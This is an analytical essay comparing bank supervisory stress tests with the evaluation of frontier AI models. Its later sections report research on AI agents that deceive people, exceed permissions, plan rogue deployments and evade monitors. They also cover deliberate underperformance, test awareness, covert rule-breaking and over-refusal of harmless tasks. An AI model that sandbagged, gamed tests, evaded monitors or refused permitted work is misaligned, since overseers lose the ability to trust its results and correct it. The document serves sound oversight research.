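Suppose a supervisor wants to know whether three developers' models could help the hospital attackers. It publishes 100 practice tasks and asks each developer to report its model's score on them. It then runs the same tasks itself, followed by 200 private tasks it wrote to be equally hard.

The supervisor has set the danger mark at 35% of the private tasks. Because 200 tasks are only a sample, it calculates a 95% range around each score *p*:

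*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/200).

If the whole range is above 35%, the developer must restrict the model's hacking abilities to vetted customers. If the whole range is below 35%, the supervisor takes no action. If the range includes 35%, the supervisor runs more tasks.

| Developer | Its own score, published tasks | Supervisor's score, published tasks | Supervisor's score, private tasks | 95% range, private tasks | Result |
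| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 33% | 31% | 25–37% | Run more tasks |
| B | 22% | 45% | 44% | 37–51% | Restrict |
| C | 48% | 50% | 27% | 21–33% | No action |

The supervisor's results reverse the order of the developers' own scores, which made B's model look the safest and C's the most dangerous. B's model scored twice as high when the supervisor ran the same tasks, so B's testers probably did not try hard enough, and their records might show that they used poor tools. C's testers did their job, but their model's score nearly halved on new tasks, so it had probably been trained on solutions to the published ones.

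The private tasks are unlikely to be harder, since A's and B's models each scored about the same on both sets. Testing several companies at once makes this comparison possible. Bernanke made a similar point about 2009, when comparing banks helped supervisors spot outliers and judge how good each bank's estimates were.

Familiarity with the published tasks made C's model look more dangerous than it was. In a test of safeguards, familiarity would have the opposite effect, because a model that had learned to refuse a published list of harmful requests would score well but might still answer new ones.

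If the supervisor's tools are poor, the common test will underestimate all three models, and the close agreement between the results will be falsely reassuring. The supervisor can partly check for this by comparing its scores with the developers', because a developer that reports a higher score has found something the supervisor missed.

### The dispute over secret models

B would want to see the private tasks before accepting the result, and the supervisor would want to keep them secret. American banks and the Federal Reserve have had a similar argument for years.

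The Federal Reserve gave only a broad description of its loss models until 2018. From 2019 it revealed certain equations and key variables, and showed what the models predicted for hypothetical sets of loans, according to a Duke University blog post, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). It still did not reveal the full models.

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) works out mathematically what a regulator gains and loses by revealing its model. Suppose the model assumes that loans on office buildings lose 6% in a recession. A bank that knows this, and expects its own office loans to lose 12%, can make more of them and still pass the test. But if the bank doesn't know whether the model assumes 4% or 15%, it may turn down sound loans for fear of failing.

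The regulator can reduce that fear by making the test easier, so secrecy combined with an easier test is sometimes the best policy. Leitner and Williams found that in other cases the regulator should reveal something, for example when banks have a strong appetite for risk or a shortage of capital would do little harm. The best policy therefore depends on the circumstances, and a regulator cannot determine from theory alone how much a particular bank would game a particular model.

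Secrecy also hides the regulator's mistakes. Kupiec argues in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that outsiders cannot check the accuracy of confidential models, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to show how inaccurate models could push banks into costly decisions.

In December 2024, banking and business groups sued the Federal Reserve in federal court in Ohio. They argued that its stress-test models and scenarios in effect set binding capital requirements, so the law required it to publish them and take public comment, as with any other rule. The Federal Reserve had announced the day before that it would make the test more open. Michelle Bowman, now its vice chair for supervision, later complained that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

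On 24 October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed inviting public comment on its stress test models, later material changes to them and each year's scenarios. A second proposal that day asked for comments on the 2026 scenarios (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). The Board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). The Board will also average each bank's results over two years to make capital requirements steadier.

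The banks therefore got most of what they wanted. In the June 2026 test, their total capital fell by less than in any year since 2020 (Campbell's *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, 2026). The banks may have been stronger or the test easier, and we can't tell which from the total alone. The result did not change any bank's requirement, because the Federal Reserve had frozen the buffers through 2027, when it may recalculate them with models that reflect the public's comments (FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*).

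Averaging scores over two years would be a mistake in AI. If a developer's model scored 15% on the hospital test last year and its successor scores 50%, the average is 32.5%. That is below the danger mark of 35%, but attackers would be using the new model, which scores above it.

### Hidden test questions

A developer that had to delay a release after failing a secret test would probably make the same legal argument as the banks. An AI supervisor has a better answer than the Federal Reserve had. The Federal Reserve's models contain judgements that banks can reasonably want to dispute, such as how badly office loans do in a recession. Hidden tasks, however, can be a fair sample of skills that the supervisor has described publicly, just as a driving examiner publishes the rules of the road but not the test route.

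The supervisor could publish its scenarios, scoring rules, danger marks and old tasks, and keep its current tasks secret. Developers could then challenge the 35% mark in court without anyone having to disclose a secret task. Some scenarios would have to stay secret too, because a detailed plan for a biological attack is dangerous in itself. Vague rules would cause a problem like the one Leitner and Williams describe, because a developer that could not find out what a biology test covered might make its model refuse ordinary medical questions.

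In a 2024 study, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues measured how much familiarity with a test can matter by writing about 1,200 new problems to match a popular public set. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about as well as before. Public tests are therefore not always misleading, but measuring how misleading one is requires a private test.

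Hidden questions protect a test only if the developer cannot get them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written for the research organisation Epoch AI. A month later, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Outsiders had believed the problems were secret from every developer. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and nobody has shown that it did. Epoch AI began creating a smaller set that OpenAI would not see. A supervisor should own its tasks outright and replace them regularly, since each test sends them through the developer's servers.

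Developers still need a way to contest a bad result. In the invented example, B might say that its model had solved some tasks through a fault in the practice network. The supervisor could ask a few outside specialists, accepted by both sides and bound to secrecy, to check the 88 tasks that B's model solved. If they threw out 12 as faulty, B's score would fall to 76 out of 188, or 40%, with a range of about 33–47%. That range includes 35%, so B would face more tests before any restriction. Because such an appeal can change the outcome, the supervisor should hear it before publishing.

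### What government testers have published

Government testers have published less than their access would suggest. In 2024, the AI Security Institute published test results for four models from major companies but identified the models only by colour, so readers could not tell which developer's model each result described. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models and mostly described trends. The report found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The institute's testers had also found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

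Some results name the model. The British institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, while the best earlier model included solved 35%. The challenges were publicly available, so solutions to some of them might have been in o1's training data.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both completed the British institute's 32-step simulated cyberattack within a month, according to Aesop Academy's (2026) summary of an investment firm's newsletter. The summary also gives the institute's estimate that models' hacking ability was doubling every four months. The institute's earlier *Trends Report* estimated that the length of hacking tasks was doubling about every eight months. If the two figures measure roughly the same thing, a yearly test on the Federal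 Reserve's timetable would miss about three doublings.

CAISI's most detailed public comparison concerned Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone can download the models. The Commerce Department promoted the results as evidence of American superiority, which illustrates a danger of relying on comparisons from a government that also promotes its own industry. The figures may well be right, but CAISI could have dispelled suspicion of bias by publishing equally detailed results for American developers. It became less likely to do so after it was reportedly ordered in June 2026 to stop publishing capability reports.

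*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations by METR, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three, done with no company involvement, were all of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, Chinese companies that offer their models' weights for download. If a model's weights aren't public, a tester without legal powers can examine it independently only after release, and only with the access an ordinary customer gets.

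### METR's comparison of four developers

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, is the closest any outside evaluator has come to a stress test of several developers at once. During February and March, METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the most capable models each company was using internally. It asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

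METR ran six standard tests, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own systems. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they often deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

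METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. Part of the evidence came from METR's three-week visit to Anthropic, where its researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models have to do most of their hard thinking in writing, where a monitor can read it.

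METR tested companies on a schedule instead of waiting for each release, so it could include models that the public had never seen. But it depended on the companies for much of what it knew about their monitoring and internal use of AI. Its main conclusions also describe the four companies as a group. A supervisor would need a separate result for each, because good controls at three companies would not contain a rogue deployment at the fourth.

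METR also warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, although it grew out of a test OpenAI had set up. METR began a second round of assessments in August, five months after the first had ended. A supervisor may need to leave a shorter gap between assessments, because a developer can put many new models to work in five months.

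## Supervisory stress tests that missed the risk

A supervisor that runs its own tests can still get the wrong answer, and the public may trust that answer more than a company's claims. American and European supervisors have passed financial firms that needed rescuing within months, and have prepared banks for the wrong kind of crisis.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee mortgages that other companies make. By mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. Their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), spent almost a decade designing a stress test for them, which took effect in 2002. Every quarter, OFHEO calculated how much capital each company would need to survive ten years of bad conditions, with interest rates rising or falling sharply and house prices following the path they had taken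 in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993. It then added 30% for management failures and other operating risks.

In 2002, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded in a paper that Fannie Mae published that a company meeting this standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force, through June 2008. The government took control of both companies that September, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

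*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) attributes the failure partly to the equations OFHEO used to predict defaults. OFHEO estimated them from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated them, although lending changed a great deal. In the older data, people who had borrowed more than 90% of their home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60%. In newer data, they were 16 times as likely by the end of 2008. OFHEO's equations predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years, but the actual figure was 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

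The house-price scenario was also too mild. Prices fell 11% from their peak in the test and almost 18% in reality. In the test, they even rose slightly for the first two and a half years, when new loans become increasingly likely to default.

Frame and colleagues reran the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. The table shows when each version would have projected losses above 0.45% of the loans, the minimum capital the law required against guarantees. The added variables include borrowers' credit scores and local unemployment.

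| Equations | House prices | Losses first exceed 0.45% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OFHEO's originals | OFHEO's path | Third quarter of 2008, when the companies failed |
| Re-estimated every quarter | OFHEO's path | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| OFHEO's originals | Actual path | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | Actual path | By the third quarter of 2006 |

The last version depends on hindsight, since nobody at OFHEO knew what house prices would do. Re-estimating the equations required only data that existed at the time, and it would have shown expected defaults climbing from 2005. This was the clearest early sign, but few people were looking for it. A 2006 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called for a better test, but it focused on the companies' exposure to interest rates.

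Even the improved versions gave little warning, because OFHEO tested only the loans the companies already held. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Congress's audit office had advised against including future loans because any assumptions about them would be speculative.

The law made the test hard to update by requiring it to be specific enough for anyone to reproduce. OFHEO therefore published every equation, and any important change would have required another round of public comment. Publishing the equations also let the companies see which risks the test overlooked. The companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, while OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget each year. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial 2005 budget barred OFHEO from spending the money until its director was replaced.

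Every AI test should therefore have a refresh date, after which its results no longer count. Supervisors need to update more than the tasks, because the level of danger that a given score indicates also changes. Suppose a model scored 25% on the hospital hacking test last year, below the danger mark of 35%. If examiners run the same model again with this year's software tools and it scores 40%, last year's pass is out of date even though the model hasn't changed. The law should let the supervisor make such updates without a new round of public comment each time.

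Examiners should also check that each scenario is at least as severe as the worst incident on record. Many agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face, so a test in which one agent works alone would be milder than a real incident. Matching the worst past incident may not be enough, since OFHEO took its house-price path from a real regional slump and the later national slump was worse.

### The Irish banks in 2010

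In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors, a group of national authorities, published the results of a stress test of 91 banks that held 65% of the European Union's banking assets. The scenario combined a second recession in 2010 and 2011 with a rise in governments' borrowing costs. To pass, a bank had to keep its Tier 1 capital, a broad measure of its ability to absorb losses, at or above 6% of its risk-weighted assets. Seven banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion (*Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise*, 2010).

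Two Irish banks took part and both passed. Bank of Ireland would have ended with a capital ratio of 7.1%. Allied Irish Banks (AIB) would have ended with about 6.5%, but RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that this figure assumed the bank would complete a plan to raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year. That assumption probably explains why, in AIB's own announcement, the recession alone raised its capital ratio from 7.0% to 7.2%. The Central Bank of Ireland said neither bank needed more capital than it had already required in March.

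Banks borrow much of their money for short periods and lend it for long ones, so they can fail within days if lenders stop renewing their loans. Irish banks lost large amounts of funding that autumn and replaced it with loans from central banks. On 27 November the government applied for a €67.5 billion rescue from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. A new test the following March found that four Irish banks needed €24 billion, including €13.3 billion for Allied Irish Banks and €5.2 billion for Bank of Ireland, as ForexLive reported. The new test used a stricter standard, but the total was nearly seven times the shortfall the committee had found in the whole European Union.

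The 2010 test measured banks' capital but not their funding. The committee also ruled out a default by any European government. It assumed that government bonds would lose value, with Irish bonds falling 12.8% and Greek bonds 23.1%. But it applied these losses only to bonds in a bank's trading book, which holds what the bank may soon sell, and not to bonds the bank planned to keep. European governments had just set up a fund to prevent a default. Vítor Constâncio, vice-president of the European Central Bank, said it would have been "self-contradictory" to consider one, according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*.

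Irish banks, however, had a bigger problem than government bonds. *The banking crisis in Ireland* (Baudino, Murphy and Svoronos, 2020) blames years of reckless property lending and reports that banks gave their supervisors incomplete, poor-quality data. A funding test would have shown how much the banks relied on central banks but not how bad their loans were. Central bank lending to Irish banks, the warning sign, was already large in January 2010, at about €90 billion. By November it was about €140 billion, or around 85% of Ireland's annual output.

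The test also left out Anglo Irish Bank and Irish Nationwide, the two most troubled lenders. Each country had to include its largest banks until they covered half of its banking sector, and the two Irish banks that took part were enough to meet that requirement. In early 2010 the Irish state had put €8.3 billion into Anglo Irish and €2.7 billion into Irish Nationwide. Investors would have learned little new about those two banks from a test. But the state was also guaranteeing most of the other banks' debts, so a realistic test of Allied Irish Banks had to account for how much money the state would have left after supporting those two.

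### Dexia in 2011

A new body, the European Banking Authority, ran the next test and published results for 90 banks in July 2011. It used a narrower measure of capital, core Tier 1, and a pass mark of 5%. Dexia, a Belgian and French lender, started with €17.0 billion of this capital against €140.8 billion of risk-weighted assets, or 12.1%. The European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) shows both of the Belgian banks it tested above 10% after the stress. The Financial Times, as quoted by Better Markets, said Dexia had emerged as "one of the safest banks in Europe".

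Less than 12 weeks later, Dexia was close to collapse. International lenders had become nervous about its €21 billion of bonds from weaker governments, including Greece's and Italy's, and increasingly refused to fund it, according to a press report quoted in Better Markets' *Dexia brought to a halt* (2011). In October the Belgian state bought Dexia's Belgian bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of the group's borrowing.

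The authority again assumed that no government would default, but it now made banks set money aside for losses on bonds they planned to keep. For the weakest bonds not yet in default, it assumed a 36% chance of default and a 40% loss if one occurred, for an expected loss of about 15% of the bond's value. In late October, euro-area leaders asked private holders of Greek bonds to accept a 50% cut.

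Andrea Enria, the authority's chairman, told members of the European Parliament that the test had failed to reassure markets, "especially due to the treatment of sovereign exposures", City A.M. reported. But Dexia might have passed even if the test had assumed harsher losses on bonds. Ignoring other losses, the bank could have lost almost half the value of the €21 billion before its capital fell to 5%. Its lenders withdrew long before that, and the authority had allowed for funding becoming more expensive but not for it becoming unavailable.

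People had pointed to this danger in July. A post on Finextra, a financial technology site, called the lack of a liquidity test controversial. The authority itself warned in its report that a worsening debt crisis could make funding scarcer as well as more expensive, but it left that scarcity out of its calculations.

AI examiners should list every harm their test excludes by assumption and explain why. Some of these assumptions depend on promises. A test might exclude theft of a model's weights because the developer has promised to protect them, just as the European tests excluded default because governments had promised to prevent it. Anthropic's hacking tests relied on the assumption that the network was sealed, but it was connected to the internet. Examiners could repeat each test without its most important assumption. If the result is too sensitive to publish, they could at least share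 it with the developer.

The European Banking Authority was also in a weak position to deliver bad news. It had only 94 staff in 2012 and depended on national supervisors to check banks' loan quality and earnings forecasts. The European Court of Auditors noted that these supervisors also provided 60% of the authority's funding. They had reason to defend their own banks. The American regulators of 2009 had public money ready for any bank that failed, but the European authority later complained that it had lacked a "common financial safety net", according to FIRSTonline.

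Pressure on a supervisor to reassure is hard to detect from its results alone. An AI supervisor could ask its testers to write down, before testing begins, how many developers they expect to fail and why. It should also keep every draft score and the reason for each change. Banks in the 2011 test submitted their figures three times, and some results changed materially. The authority said it was applying its method more consistently. That may well be true, but a later reviewer would need the drafts to check.

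### American scenarios before the 2023 failures

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, and First Republic Bank followed in May. The Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test did not include any of them, and every bank it tested kept enough capital under its scenario. That scenario was a deep recession in which unemployment rose to 10%, short-term interest rates stayed near zero and long-term rates fell below 1%. Instead, the economy avoided a recession, inflation rose, and within a year the Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to above 4.5%.

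The direction of interest rates mattered because bond prices fall when rates rise. Take a ten-year bond that costs $100 and pays $1.50 a year. It is worth about $107 if market rates fall to 0.75%, and about $80 if they rise to 4%. A bank full of such bonds would have looked stronger in the Federal Reserve's scenario but been in serious trouble when rates actually rose.

Silicon Valley Bank's parent company passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, but transitional rules delayed its first stress test until 2024. The Federal Reserve tests holding companies, so it did not test Signature and First Republic, which had none. Tarullo notes that the three banks ranked only 16th, 29th and 14th by size among American banks at the end of 2022. Yet the first two failures caused enough fear of further runs that the authorities took extraordinary measures over a single weekend.

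Including Silicon Valley Bank in the stress test would probably not have changed the outcome, because the test assumed falling interest rates. Even a rising-rate scenario might have missed the problem. At the end of 2022, the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, and it had about $16 billion of equity. Accounting rules let the bank leave that loss out of its capital, so the test would have had to count the loss as well as assume rising rates. A capital test also doesn't model a run like the one the following March, when customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. Signature failed mainly because its depositors fled after Silicon Valley Bank's collapse, which a different interest-rate scenario would not have captured. A rising-rate scenario would have been more useful for First Republic, which had made many long-term mortgages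 at low fixed rates.

Silicon Valley Bank's published accounts showed the bond losses. In February 2023 the Federal Reserve added an experimental scenario with higher inflation to its stress tests, but only for the trading books of the eight largest banks.

A supervisor of AI models would make a similar mistake by using scenarios that all begin the same way. If every scenario involves outsiders misusing a public chatbot, the supervisor will learn little about an internal agent that attacks the developer's own systems. The supervisor should include at least one scenario that contradicts its main expectation.

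The supervisor should also publish a list of the developers and models it left out, including internal prototypes like the one in the July attack. A size threshold is a reasonable way to choose whom to test, but a developer that crosses it should face its first test within weeks, because a delay like Silicon Valley Bank's could last several generations of models. Gaps in coverage also tend to recur. The European Court of Auditors found in *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) that the 2018 European test had excluded certain risky banks, and The Brussels Times reported that the test's simulated shocks were milder than those of 2008.

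### What a test can achieve when its forecast is wrong

Defenders of the European tests can point to the capital that banks raised before the 2011 results. Twenty banks would have failed the test on their balance sheets at the end of 2010, with a shortfall of about €27 billion. The authority let banks count money they raised by the end of April, and they raised about €50 billion. Only eight then failed, with a shortfall of €2.5 billion. Some banks would have raised capital anyway, but the deadline gave them a strong reason to hurry. Dexia didn't have that reason because it expected to pass comfortably.

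The tests also made banks publish their holdings of government bonds, so investors could apply their own harsher assumptions. Ian Gordon, a bank analyst quoted by the Mail & Guardian, called the 2010 results a valuable snapshot for this reason. An AI supervisor could get the same benefit by publishing its test conditions and the developer's safeguards in enough detail for other specialists to disagree with its conclusion.

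The European Commission defended Dexia's result by saying that the debt crisis had worsened since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). This is a weak argument, because a stress test is meant to show what happens when conditions worsen. Frame and colleagues, writing about severity in general, argue more convincingly that a scenario harsh enough to prevent every failure could cost more in lost lending than it saves. A failure under worse conditions therefore does not prove that the scenario was badly chosen.

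A stress test can also calm a panic, as the 2009 American test did. The Irish Times reported that shares in Allied Irish Banks rose by as much as 5.4% on the first trading day after the 2010 results, but Ireland needed its rescue four months later.

The argument that stress tests push banks to raise capital applies to AI better than the argument that they restore confidence. A developer that knows its safeguards will be tested may repair them first, and examiners could measure the improvement by testing before the announcement and again afterwards. Restoring confidence matters less for AI because a frontier model, unlike a bank, does not become more dangerous when people lose confidence in it.

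## Deciding whether a test result can be believed

A model that fails a test of a dangerous skill may lack the skill. It may also have had too little time or the wrong tools, refused the task, run into a fault in the test, or failed on purpose. The score can be the same in all five cases, so examiners need to tell them apart before they report that a model is safe.

| Reason for the low score | Check | Result that points to this reason |
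| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty test | Run a known solution in the same test environment | The known solution fails too |
| Refusal | Read the transcripts, then repeat the test on a helpful-only version with filters off | The score rises once the model stops refusing |
| Poor elicitation | Allow more computing, more attempts and better tools | The score rises with effort |
| Deliberate underperformance | Train the model briefly on correct solutions, and do the same with a comparable model known to be trying | The score rises much more than the other model's |
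| Inability | Do all of the above | The score stays low |

Examiners can only infer that a model is unable to do a task by ruling out the other reasons it might have failed. They should first check that the test itself works, since a broken task makes every later check misleading.

### How much effort changes a score

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far scores depend on elicitation. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same five public tests. Each model could use more tokens (the words and word fragments it reads and writes) than testers usually allow and could submit up to 999 answers to a task. It summarised its earlier work when it ran out of room for more text.

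| Test | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
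| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so readers should not add them together. The gains from larger budgets on the first two tests also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems.

McFadyen and colleagues credited each model with its best answer, which measures some dangers better than others. A hacker can see when a break-in has worked, but someone following a model's laboratory instructions may not know which of five versions is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly raised scores by 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it did not.

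Hacking scores depend heavily on how many tokens a model can use. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks were solved only when models could use at least 10 million tokens. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million, they could complete tasks of about 14 hours at the same rate. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the hardest ones first. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, so a supervisor that never raised its budget would underestimate how quickly models were improving.

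A low budget can still be useful for comparing models. AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens in some of its work because models succeeded too often without it for the institute to calculate how long a task they could manage. A supervisor can both compare models and measure what they can do by reporting the score at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability. The largest budget should at least match what the attackers in the scenario could afford, such as the $20,000 in the invented attack on a hospital.

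Examiners also have to decide how many tasks to set aside for tuning their prompts. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the international network of government AI institutes, suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% unseen for the final score. This can leave too few unseen tasks for a precise score. If examiners keep 50 of 200 tasks and the model solves 31% of them, the 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 44%, compared with 25% to 37% if all 200 were used for the score. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a supervisor would do better to decide first how many unseen tasks it needs.

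### Refusals and broken tests

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks. One model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. The transcripts of those attempts ran to about 800 messages each, and 95% of the model's own messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually typed the refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate counted these refusals as failures to solve the tasks. Three other models tended to give up, declaring a task impossible or asking the user for help.

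Models also refuse harmless work. In *ORBIT-Q* (2026), a test of agents that write programs for quantum computers, two tasks ended early because the agent classified exploring a software library on its own machine as a cybersecurity matter.

Examiners should report refusals separately from failures. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 tasks, fails 50 and refuses 30. Its score is 20% if refusals count as failures and 29% if examiners leave them out. Both figures may be wrong, because the model may have refused the most dangerous tasks, which could also be the hardest or the easiest. Only repeating the test with the helpful-only version would show how many of the refused tasks the model can solve. In a test of safeguards, the same 30 refusals would count in the model's favour.

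Faults in the test can matter just as much. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) re-examined a test in which agents handle requests from airline customers. They found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised the share of tasks that agents solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents. These figures imply that, on average, the agents solved fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks on all five attempts.

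To find faulty tasks, Kirgis and colleagues looked first for those that almost every agent failed, especially where better agents did worse. Deleting such tasks requires care, because removing failures always raises the score. Kirgis and colleagues had AI models judge each attempt without seeing whether it had passed, then checked every question by hand. A supervisor could go further and have people who have not seen any scores decide which tasks are faulty.

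Examiners will need AI tools to search thousands of long transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, CAISI and METR, says that these tools look promising for finding explicit signs of cheating, but that their effectiveness varies.

### Leaked answers and inconsistent ones

Leaked answers raise a score, so high scores need checking too. A model may have seen the answers in training, or it may find them during the test. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents found solutions to hacking challenges on blogs, opened a test's own dataset on a website, or read the corrected version of a program in its change history. Private tasks protect against answers in the training data, but examiners have to check the transcript to catch an agent looking up a solution. Cutting off the internet prevents most of these searches but makes the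 test less like a real attack.

Training a model on descriptions of a test can distort its results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which further training on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer, even though the models wrote nothing about being in a test. A supervisor that publishes its methods should therefore expect later models to be trained on them. It can respond by changing the settings and characters in its scenarios while still measuring the same behaviour.

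Models also don't always answer the same question the same way. NAAIMES warns that answers vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how servers group requests. If a model solves a task half the time, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries and a 3% chance of succeeding every time. An attacker who can try again needs only one success, so examiners should use the 97% figure for a dangerous skill. For a safeguard that has to work every time, they should use the chance that it holds in all five tries. In either case, they should report the number of tries with the result.

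### Deliberate underperformance

Researchers have shown that models can underperform on purpose when prompted to. For AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, one team at the institute trained five models, some to underperform on certain tests and the rest as decoys. A second team tried ten methods to identify the underperformers.

The second team had very little success working from the models' outputs. The transcripts contained no obvious clues, and prompts asking the models to admit what they were doing did not reliably expose them. Probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations, worked better at first. They became less useful when the first team gave the models harmless quirks, such as switching languages, that set off false alarms.

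Training was the most effective method. Training on a single correct example from the test restored a model's full performance in every case. But the same training also improved models that had not been underperforming on purpose, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been. Training also requires access that outside testers often lack, and it works badly on open-ended tasks for which nobody can write a perfect answer.

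A supervisor that only needs to know how dangerous a model could be can use the score after training. If training raises a model's score from 10% to 50%, examiners should treat the model as able to do half the tasks, whatever the reason for the first score. They would still want to know the reason, because a model that hid its ability in one test might deceive them in others. Finding the reason may be easier with a real model than in AISI's experiment. The institute points out that a model acting on its own would probably have to reason about when to underperform, and examiners might see that reasoning.

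### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognizes it is being tested can behave better than it would in use. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that the share of runs in which o3 stated awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% on tests of whether it behaved as intended, but stayed at zero on tests of ability. They traced the rise to a phase of training that improved the model's abilities, before any safety training.

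On this evidence, tests of behaviour are more at risk than tests of skill, although the figures include only what the model wrote down. In one test of whether o3 would falsify records, wider reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of runs at the end of this phase to 2.7% in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing its suspicions down. They also found that the model increasingly used odd words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was grading it, which a search for the word "test" would miss.

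A model's awareness that it is being tested does not always change its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes the evidence as mixed, but cites work by Aranguri and Bloom in which this awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. Awareness may also make safety training look more effective than it is. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, special training cut o3's rate of covert rule-breaking from 13% to 0.4%, but the model's growing ability to recognise tests may have distorted the result.

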